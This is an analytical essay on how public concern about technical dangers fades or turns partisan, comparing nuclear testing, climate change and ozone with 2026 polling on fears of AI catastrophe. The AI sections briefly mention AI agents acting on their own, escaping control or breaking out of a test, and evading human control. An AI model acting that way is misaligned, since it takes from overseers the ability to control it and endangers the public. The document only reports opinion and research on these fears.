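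The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved in September 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, although the comparison is a little unfair because the earlier period included most of a moratorium that lasted nearly three years. The weapons also improved, with engineers fitting up to sixteen separately aimed warheads to a single missile. Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at MIT, concluded in 1975 that the treaty might have been good for the environment but had been a disaster for arms control.

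Public concern fell steeply anyway. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of problems people named. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons became scarce. The Student Peace Union disbanded after only 25 delegates came to its convention in the spring of 1964.

Boyer offers several reasons why concern about nuclear weapons declined after the treaty. Treaties and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely, and the end of visible tests made the weapons seem unreal. Hopes for cheap nuclear power made the atom seem less threatening. Strategy passed to a small circle of experts, whose theory of deterrence suggested that the stockpiles kept the peace. The Vietnam War also contributed, as did the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s, which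 had little patience with SANE. Boyer sets aside two popular explanations, that people numb themselves to an unbearable threat and that the arms industry manages what they think. Both were at work throughout the Cold War, so they cannot explain why concern rose in one decade and sank in the next.

The dates help to separate these explanations. Vietnam can't easily account for the empty convention of 1964, since the major American escalation came in February 1965 and the first campus teach-in a month later. The war also doesn't explain why concern stayed low in 1976, after it had ended. But it had a very large effect in the years between. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems facing the nation, 63% of people mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, testing and the spread of nuclear weapons shared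 item nine on an agenda that was mostly about Vietnam. SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name in 1969.

The effect of the treaty is harder to separate from that of the general thaw that produced it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that the public had turned away because of the treaty, the easing of the conflict over Cuba and friendlier signs between the two powers. Boyer gives no poll figures between 1959 and 1965, so we can't tell when in those six years the drop came. The campaign against testing offers some evidence that the treaty mattered. Before 1963, opposition to testing had grown when relations with Moscow improved and shrunk when they worsened. After 1963, relations improved but the campaign collapsed. Fallout from American and Soviet tests, which was why many people had joined, had ended by then. This evidence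 is only suggestive, because opposing tests is different from fearing war.

The treaty also affected the next generation of activists. Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the New Left, cited it in a 1963 manifesto as evidence that the government wanted to avoid nuclear war and could be expected to succeed. The group turned to poverty, civil rights and, later, Vietnam. Its organisers found that people in poor neighbourhoods cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

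The treaty probably contributed to the decline, partly because it gave people what they had asked for. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some campaigners were exhausted after ten years. The sociologist David Meyer describes the times when activists forced nuclear weapons into public view and won some reform as modest wins that took extraordinary effort. That seems to fit 1963. Parents got cleaner milk, but the scientists who had wanted the weapons controlled got very little, and they had almost no public support for more than a decade afterwards. Mass concern returned in the early 1980s.

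### Climate change and the parties

Climate change was a question for scientists for most of a century, until a few of them took it to the public during the hot summer of 1988. The American Institute of Physics history *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* recounts how the science then became entangled with a fight over the cost of regulation, and corporations and conservatives spent heavily to spread doubt. In the autumn of 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions.

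Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, interviewed 688 adults in September and October 1997, just before that campaign, and a new sample of 725 between December and February, just after it. Meanwhile, newspaper stories on global warming rose from 214 in one three-month period to 519 in the next, and television stories rose from 12 to 224.

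Opinion in the country as a whole hardly moved. The share of people who thought the world had been warming went from 77% to 79%. Among the most committed partisans the picture was different:

| View | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73%, 87% | 68%, 69% | 5, 18 points |
| It will warm in future | 75%, 77% | 66%, 55% | 9, 22 points |
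| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88%, 94% | 84%, 80% | 4, 14 points |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74%, 84% | 67%, 70% | 7, 14 points |

Krosnick and colleagues describe Democrats moving towards the administration and Republicans away from it, but the data don't show this on every question. On past warming, the gap grew because Democrats moved while Republicans stayed where they were. On future warming, it grew almost entirely because Republicans moved. On foreign aid, both groups moved in the same direction.

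The surveys also include few strong partisans. If each survey reached about 100 on each side, the 13-point growth in the first gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap widened on all four questions, which makes chance less likely, though the same people answered all four. Later polls are stronger evidence for the result. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party became a steadily stronger predictor of environmental concern, with global warming an especially clear case. People sorted themselves by party only as they learned about the issue and where the leaders stood on it.

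Two of the other signs were missing in 1997. Attention had risen, and the share of people who called global warming extremely important to them personally grew from 9% to 11%. Majorities of strong Republicans still gave the worried answer to every question in the table. There was a hint of the third sign, as the share willing to pay more for electricity, gas and oil to reduce air pollution fell from 77% to 72%.

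The new party gap didn't defeat the treaty either. In July 1997, before Clinton's campaign began, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound rich countries without binding developing ones on the same timetable, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate. Someone who studied only public opinion would probably have blamed polarisation for the treaty's failure, which trade and the cost of energy had already made likely.

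*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage, using yearly figures from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly ones from 2001. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism about climate science, including among Republican supporters. Merkley and Stecula call this a backlash, in which people move away from a view because the other party's leaders hold it. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to test whether the cues caused the changes.

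Their account competes with the one about paid doubt, and news coverage from 1997 partly supports it. Of the stories that Krosnick and colleagues collected during the debate, only 15% in newspapers and 8% on television contained any expression of doubt that warming existed. But the count left out talk radio and advertising, which also carried the argument. Money may also have influenced politicians first, who then gave the cues. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who follow the news are more doubtful about climate change, while following the news makes no difference to their doubts about evolution. That is hard to explain if conservatives simply distrust scientists.

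In *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, Leifeld and Fisher (2025) found that polarisation over climate change among politicians and lobbyists varied irregularly over time. They contrast an intrinsic view, in which climate beliefs become part of people's identity and positions grow steadily more extreme, with an instrumental view, in which politicians play up the division when it can win them support. They coded 1,150 testimonies to Congress and 5,256 newspaper articles from Florida, Nevada, North Carolina and Ohio, mostly from 2013 to early 2017, and recorded whether each speaker agreed or disagreed with up to nine beliefs. Their polarisation score is highest when two camps of equal size agree internally and contradict each other.

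In Congress, the score peaked between May and September 2015, around the release of President Obama's Clean Power Plan, which required power companies to cut carbon emissions. A smaller peak came in February 2015, when Congress approved the Keystone XL oil pipeline against his wishes. The score fell after the larger peak and was low in the summer of 2016, during a presidential campaign. A typhoon, a severe cold wave and most major international climate reports had little effect. Leifeld and Fisher conclude that domestic politics drives the peaks, because politicians have nobody to blame for a storm.

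The rise and fall is convincing, but the proposed causes are less so. Each point on the curve for Congress draws on fifty weeks of testimony, so a peak can't be dated to a particular month or linked to a particular bill. The researchers matched peaks to events by eye, using a list they compiled with ChatGPT's help. The list wrongly identifies John Kasich, Ohio's Republican governor, as a Democrat. They also counted the Paris climate conference as a domestic event because of Obama's role in it. Their score rises when more people take part, so it partly measures attendance.

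None of this contradicts Guber, who studied voters over twenty years, whereas Leifeld and Fisher studied what political elites said in public over about four. Politicians may hold steady, opposed views and voice them only when doing so helps them politically. The difference between holding and voicing a view matters a lot for displacement, since a quiet year in Congress could mean either that the division has ended or that politicians see no advantage in raising it.

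In the 1990s, scientists and environmentalists demanded that Congress set a legal limit on national emissions. The House passed one in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Congress passed a very large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, without a single Republican vote. Bundling climate policy into a bill with a different label got it through Congress, but the law relied on subsidies and tax credits and set no national limit on emissions. Three years later a Republican Congress cut back many of the credits.

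### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise intact into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release their chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Newspapers explained that more ultraviolet light meant more skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and the government banned CFCs from most of them in 1978.

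Ozone depletion was another specialists' question that reached a mass audience. CFC manufacturers spent years disputing the theory that their products damaged the ozone layer. The Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, was divided. In 1987 newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel favored sun protection, such as hats and sunglasses, over a treaty. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency supported a treaty and prevailed within the government. In September 1987 the United States and other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

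The conflict remained largely between producers and those who wanted controls until the producers gave in. Some Republicans tried to make it a partisan issue. In 1995, Congressmen Tom DeLay and John Doolittle introduced bills to repeal or delay the phase-out, but the bills failed.

People also knew about fallout and global warming, so public awareness can't explain the difference. The cost of the remedy is a more likely reason. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and a family whose next refrigerator contained another gas would barely notice. Cutting carbon emissions affects heating, driving and the jobs of whole coal districts. People therefore had much less reason for solution aversion in the ozone case.

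However, the remedy was cheap partly because companies expected regulation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had shelved its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it once a treaty seemed probable. Anyone judging the issue in 1982 might reasonably have called it expensive to fix. Policy could therefore lower the cost of a remedy, at least where a few chemical firms could develop the substitutes, which they could not have done for fossil fuels.

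Party leadership made a difference too. A conservative Republican president sent the treaty to the Senate, so Republican voters had no signal to oppose it. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it without a fight. His signature didn't protect climate policy once the demands became costly and Democrats were leading the campaign for them.

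The ozone treaty came before the parties had moved so far apart, which may explain its support. A later vote allows a rough check. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that cuts hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it, but more voted against, so the era did matter. Even so, a climate measure won the support of two thirds of a polarised Senate. Chemical manufacturers had lobbied for the amendment because they expected to sell the replacements for hydrofluorocarbons, which suggests that the affected industry's position matters as much as the timing.

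### What separates the cases

The four signs line up differently in each dispute.

| Dispute | Attention to the original question | Sides follow an older cleavage | Yields to a rival aim | Original demand in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populists | Fell after 1896 | Yes: party, region and race | No polls exist | Silver never; income tax in 1913 |
| Nuclear weapons | Fell steeply after 1963 | Little sign of it | Yes, to Vietnam | Test ban without disarmament |
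| Climate change in the US | Rises and falls | Yes: party | Partly, to cost | No national limit on emissions |
| Ozone layer | Fell after the treaty | No | No | Yes |

Attention alone is a poor sign of whether an issue has been resolved. People stopped talking about the ozone layer because governments had dealt with it, but they also stopped talking about nuclear weapons, which governments had not dealt with. A count of newspaper articles would look much the same in both cases. They differ in the last column.

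The nuclear and climate cases also went wrong in opposite ways. Fallout drew in many people who shared a narrow aim, and most of them disengaged once it was met. The public stayed engaged with climate change but divided over it. A campaign that watched only for a party split would have missed the problem after 1963, when the arms race continued with very little opposition even without such a split.

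Money and industry explain more of the differences than the size of the audience does. The ozone remedy cost little, and its main opponents found a way to profit from it. Ending atmospheric tests restricted the weapons laboratories, but they could keep testing underground. Carbon limits and free silver would both have moved large sums between groups, and in both disputes people came to split along older lines. Expensive demands may therefore attract strong opponents, who look for an older quarrel to use, and absorption may be more a symptom of that opposition than a separate cause of defeat.

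Four cases can't establish that, and these weren't chosen at random. The Populists, for instance, were Schattschneider's own example. Three of the four are famous partly because something went wrong, and historians seldom write about issues that specialists raised and legislators quietly settled. Disputes that died before reaching the public are also missing. All four cases come mainly from the United States, where the two-party system makes it unusually easy for a new question to follow an existing political divide. The ozone case is the only contrast, and it differs from climate change in cost, date, industry and leadership, so it can't show which of these differences mattered.

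A fairer test would be to take every technical danger that reached a set level of news coverage in some period, record what its first advocates asked for, and follow each danger for twenty years. Without that, the cases can show that displacement happens and what it looks like in detail, but not how likely it is to happen to the next issue.

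## Is catastrophe still part of what the public fears about AI?

Most Americans still worry that AI could threaten humanity, and the share who want the president and Congress to make AI a priority tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. Yet hardly anyone names AI when pollsters ask about the country's most important problem, and more people see a high risk of hacking or job losses from AI than of extinction. The first sign of displacement is that the original question loses attention, and whether that has happened depends partly on which of these results is used to measure it.

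### From open letters to rogue agents

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the subject soon reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. In November the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

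The first complaints of displacement came from the other side of the argument, from people who thought talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Much of the public was already worried before the extinction statement. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) came out two weeks earlier, and the 61% in its title believed that AI could threaten civilisation.

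Two works warned general readers of an AI catastrophe in 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical review, traces both to the same older argument, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people and turns out to have lethal aims.

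By 2026, people who warned about AI could point to incidents as well as forecasts. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had malfunctioned, and intruders had broken into company networks. In September, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). President Trump had called such warnings a "hoax", but on 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

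### What pollsters asked in the autumn of 2026

Several pollsters ran surveys during or just after these events. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Two days earlier, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a poll in which most people saw some risk of AI destroying humanity.

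The most detailed figures are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. It found that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also gave people four positions on what American AI companies should do and asked which came closest to their own. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety is evaluated, and 47% chose slowing it down. In a separate question, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

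*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and most of the rest thought the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, far too small to put the majority in doubt.

In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters worried about AI getting out of control and endangering humanity's future, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The same article reports that 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Most respondents wanted new government regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t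 Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Demand for regulation had grown from an already high level. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported on an Annenberg center survey in which nearly two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

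Only some of these answers are about catastrophe. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of deepfakes, electricity bills or jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about people losing their jobs, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He could answer "too fast" and "more regulation" without thinking about extinction.

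A survey that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran in late September comes closer to the specialists' question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the survey asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of these voters, 58% said companies should not build it, and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. The definition must have been new to many of them, so they probably made up some of their answers on the spot.

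### Worry is not the same as priority

All of these questions described the worry to people and asked them to react. Agreeing is easy, especially with Quinnipiac's wording, since even an optimist might feel somewhat concerned that a future system "could potentially" threaten survival. Measuring salience requires questions that make people compare AI with other problems or leave them to bring it up themselves.

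Gallup (2026) asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In its *Most Important Problem* table, the closest category to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology", which drew 1% in August and September 2026 and less than half a percent in four of the five months before. In September, the government and poor leadership drew 30%, the high cost of living 13% and immigration 10%.

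Gallup's September survey began on September 1, so many of its interviews may have come before the industry's calls for a slowdown. Unemployment, the category where fears of losing work to AI might have appeared, also drew only 1% of responses. Neither catastrophe nor job losses was at the top of the public's mind, so job losses were not crowding out catastrophe there.

Ipsos (2026) is less useful here because its published categories include none for AI or technology. From 21 to 24 August, it asked 1,215 adults about the most important problem facing the country. The economy, unemployment and jobs came first with 22%, followed by threats to democracy with 13%. Anyone worried about AI would have had to choose a related category, such as jobs, or "other", which got 7%.

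Navigator did include AI when it asked people to select the top five issues for the president and Congress. The share selecting AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the largest rise of any issue Navigator tested in 2026. AI was then level with crime and taxes, but well behind inflation at 61%, jobs and the economy at 44%, and health care at 41%. Ten of the fourteen points came after August, which fits the timing of the warnings about rogue agents. However, Navigator's category covers everything about AI, so some of the people who began selecting it may have been thinking about data centres or work.

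The share of people who take the danger seriously shrinks as the question asks more of them:

| Answer | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Very concerned about it | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Sees a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% | ABC News, October |
| Puts AI among the top five issues for government | 21% | Navigator Research, October |
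| Names computers or technology as the most important problem | 1% | Gallup, September |

The polls differ in timing and method. The last two rows cover AI or technology in general, so presumably even fewer people would make catastrophe itself a priority. According to 商傳媒, Kokotajlo called AI an important consideration but said it was not most Americans' main concern and shouldn't be.

A low ranking is weak evidence of displacement, though, because an issue can't lose the public's attention unless it once had it. Most Americans had called war the country's most urgent problem before that concern faded in the 1960s, but AI has never drawn comparable concern. In the Navigator series, AI was still rising among the public's priorities in October.

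Worry has not collapsed when pollsters ask about it directly, either. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. In August 2025, 67% told them that AI would have unpredictable consequences beyond people's control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In October 2026, 62% of voters feared for humanity's future. The wording changed each time and the last figure covers only registered voters, so the small differences don't show a trend, but a drop as large as the one in the 1960s would still be visible. Over a shorter period, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) points to an increase in September 2026.

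### Where extinction ranks among the harms

Rankings of one AI harm against another show catastrophe's share of the worry more directly than rankings of AI against inflation.

In a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that ABC published on 21 October, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. For the elimination of many jobs, the figure was 65%, followed by people losing the ability to make their own decisions at 62% and greater economic inequality at 54%. Extinction came last at 33%.

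But people were judging how likely each outcome was. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% might be terrified and still not call it a high risk, so a third of the country is a large share. It is also close to the 38% whom Quinnipiac found very concerned.

Navigator's ranking looks very different. It asked people for their top two concerns about AI, and safety and security led with 44%, ahead of the economy and society with 35% each. But the safety and security category combined cyberattacks and scams with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. People worried about voice-cloning scams and people worried about human extinction would both choose it, so the 44% does not show that catastrophe is the public's leading concern.

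In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% feared it could endanger humanity. Fewer saw foreign competition (74%), big companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%) as a threat to workers. In the AP-NORC survey, however, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could give both the highest rating, and many evidently did.

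Catastrophe is less prominent when people explain their distrust in their own words. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) polled over 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 and found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. Bad actors could include terrorists with a bioweapon, but the summary doesn't show how many people had anything so extreme in mind. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026.

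Quinnipiac's question about people and machines raises the same difficulty. It asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, and only 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. The majority answer may still reflect the specialists' concern about catastrophe, which includes misuse, but "harm to humanity" may mean anything from mass fraud to an engineered plague.

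The split matters more when choosing a remedy. People who mainly fear criminals or hostile governments might be satisfied with identity checks, tighter access and heavier penalties. These measures would do little about a system that escapes its developer's control. Dealing with that risk would require the developer to limit what it builds. A politician could therefore fully address the larger group's worry without doing what many of the specialists first asked for.

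### Do worries about AI compete with each other?

Critics in 2023 assumed that warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested this assumption, which they call the distraction hypothesis, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the Zurich universities' digitalisation initiative DIZH. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

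Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. They were also much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich news item that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the finding and treats it as an example of a wider pattern, in which people who worry about one harm from AI are more likely to worry about others. The post objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" for catastrophic risk, but fairly adds in the study's favour that if she had a bias, it ran against the result she reported.

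The experiments are strong evidence that people don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry, but weaker evidence about whether issues crowd each other out in politics. A reader can worry about two things at once, while a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than months of stories about layoffs.

For concern about catastrophe to be displaced, talk of jobs or bias would have to reduce concern about extinction, which is the opposite of the effect the critics feared. Hoes and Gilardi hypothesized that talk of extinction would reduce concern about immediate harms, and no experiment of similar size seems to have been designed to test the reverse. If the worries really are complements, such an experiment should give the same result. But the result might differ, because immediate harms were the stronger worry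 in the Zurich experiments, and in Schattschneider's theory stronger conflicts displace weaker ones. A good test would show people stories about job losses and then ask them to divide a fixed number of hearings, or a fixed budget, among several dangers.

Campaigners might also shift the focus away from catastrophe themselves. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that concern rises when messages are about employment, relationships or mental health. Their paper dates from November 2025, before AI rose up Navigator's list, so its claim about mobilisation may already be out of date. If safety groups follow its evidence on messages, however, the people most worried about catastrophe will say less about it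 to the public.

News coverage is the large gap in the evidence, because no published count appears to sort the AI stories of 2026 by type of harm. Catastrophe made news that September, but so did data centres, layoffs and chatbots, and polls alone can't show whether catastrophe's share of the coverage rose or fell.

### What the experts disagree about

A mass audience that follows this argument hears experts contradict each other, and the kind of contradiction affects what newcomers can do with it. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many leading AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used several large language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Each premise was a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes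 or a value judgement. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether they contradicted each other, meaning that one person could not hold both. On existential risk, 82% of 9,182 pairs were contradictory, compared with 37% on employment and 26% on AI's effects on human relationships. An optimist about jobs can often accept most of what a pessimist fears and add that new work will appear, but optimism and pessimism about catastrophe are harder to reconcile.

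Contradictions about existential risk came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They differ over how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more in the debate about AI companions, where one guest pointed to measured reductions in loneliness and another doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good at issue.

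Podcast guests are not the public, and a show about science and technology probably encourages technical argument. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the software had to infer them and may have missed others. Even so, the result is a little encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the issue out of older conflicts. Evidence can resolve disputes over forecasts, for example when an agent breaks out of a test, and a clash of values could never produce evidence of that kind.

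Most people also have no way to check a forecast, so they have to decide whom to believe. The argument about global warming was largely about a forecast too, yet it still divided the parties.

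## Has the risk from advanced AI become a party issue?

Concern about AI catastrophe has not yet divided American voters by party as climate change did. Large majorities of Democrats and Republicans want controls on the most powerful systems, though they disagree sharply about President Trump's handling of AI. Politicians and donors disagree within both parties. The parties differ more clearly in Congress, where most sponsors of the strongest new bills are Democrats.

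### What voters in each party want

In an October 2026 poll by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive campaigners, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation of AI. If party loyalty determined people's answers, independents would probably have fallen between the two parties, so loyalty can't fully explain the 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

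Other polls also found agreement across parties. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In VOP's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), which covers 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, large majorities of both parties favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate the technology.

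The AI Policy Institute asked the questions closest to the specialists' concern about catastrophe in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute favours safety rules for AI, so it has an interest in the result. It found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should address it. Similar shares, 84% and 83%, agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it.

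The institute also asked people to choose between two policies, which is a harder test than asking whether they agree with one. The options were mandatory standards for the most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control, or no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal. 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards. The survey included only about 340 Republicans. If it included a similar number of Democrats, the five-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points and could easily be due to chance.

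The party gap depends more on question wording than the institute's summary suggests. The institute calls the party differences negligible and gives 11 points as the widest, on export controls, which Republicans favoured more. But the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a reprinted USA Today article on the same survey, gives a 12-point gap on a formal review of advanced models before release, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in favour. When the institute asked about pre-release review in another way, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats were in favour.

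The version with the wide gap appears to be the one that compared the review to new-drug approval and offered a "light touch" as the alternative. That phrase probably reminded people of the general argument about how much government should regulate business. Two questions can't establish this, but the result is consistent with party differences over AI coming from that older dispute rather than from different views of the danger.

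The parties are much further apart on Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results from 1,007 likely voters that names no sponsor, covers 15 and 16 September, during the argument over the industry's warnings. Its questions about Trump produced a far larger gap than its question about safety:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% | 5 points | AI Policy Institute, June |
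| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 points | *Trump and AI*, September |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 points | Navigator Research, October |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 points | *Trump and AI*, September |

Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure. Asked what Trump put first, 42% of Republicans answered innovation. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first, at least 15% must have wanted safety first and believed that Trump put innovation first. If AI became a test of party loyalty, these voters would have to change their minds or overlook the disagreement.

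The small gaps between the parties on AI could still grow, as they did on climate change. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans were less than ten points apart on climate change before Clinton's campaign for the Kyoto Protocol, and the gap widened within months. The AI polls described policies without party labels, so they can't show how many Republicans would still want mandatory standards if Trump denounced them, or how many Democrats would still want them if he adopted them.

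Republicans may have taken a cue from their party in October. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), the share of Republicans with a favourable view of AI rose from 47% in September to 54% in early October, just after Trump met technology executives, and the unfavourable share fell from 48% to 39%. But 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the meeting and the order Trump signed there, and Republicans had been just as favourable in December 2025. The change may only mean that the alarm of early September had faded.

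### Does either party own the issue?

A party owns an issue when voters consistently trust it more than its rival to handle the subject, as Americans have usually trusted Democrats on health care. The first polls of the autumn gave opposite results on which party voters trusted more on AI.

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a *New York Times*/Siena poll on 15 September in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%. The lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. They led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

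A week later, Rasmussen Reports published *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on its survey of 1,074 likely voters between 16 and 20 September. It described the Democrats' advantage on AI as significant. Rasmussen pays for its own polls, and its results often favour Republicans more than other pollsters' do, so the Democratic lead is hard to attribute to the pollster's leanings.

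Opinion might have shifted between the two polls, since Trump spent part of that week attacking "doomers" online. Differences in sampling and wording could also have produced the reversal. Later results were in line with Rasmussen's. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from 29 September, registered voters preferred Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. In Navigator's October survey, Democrats led by 32% to 23%.

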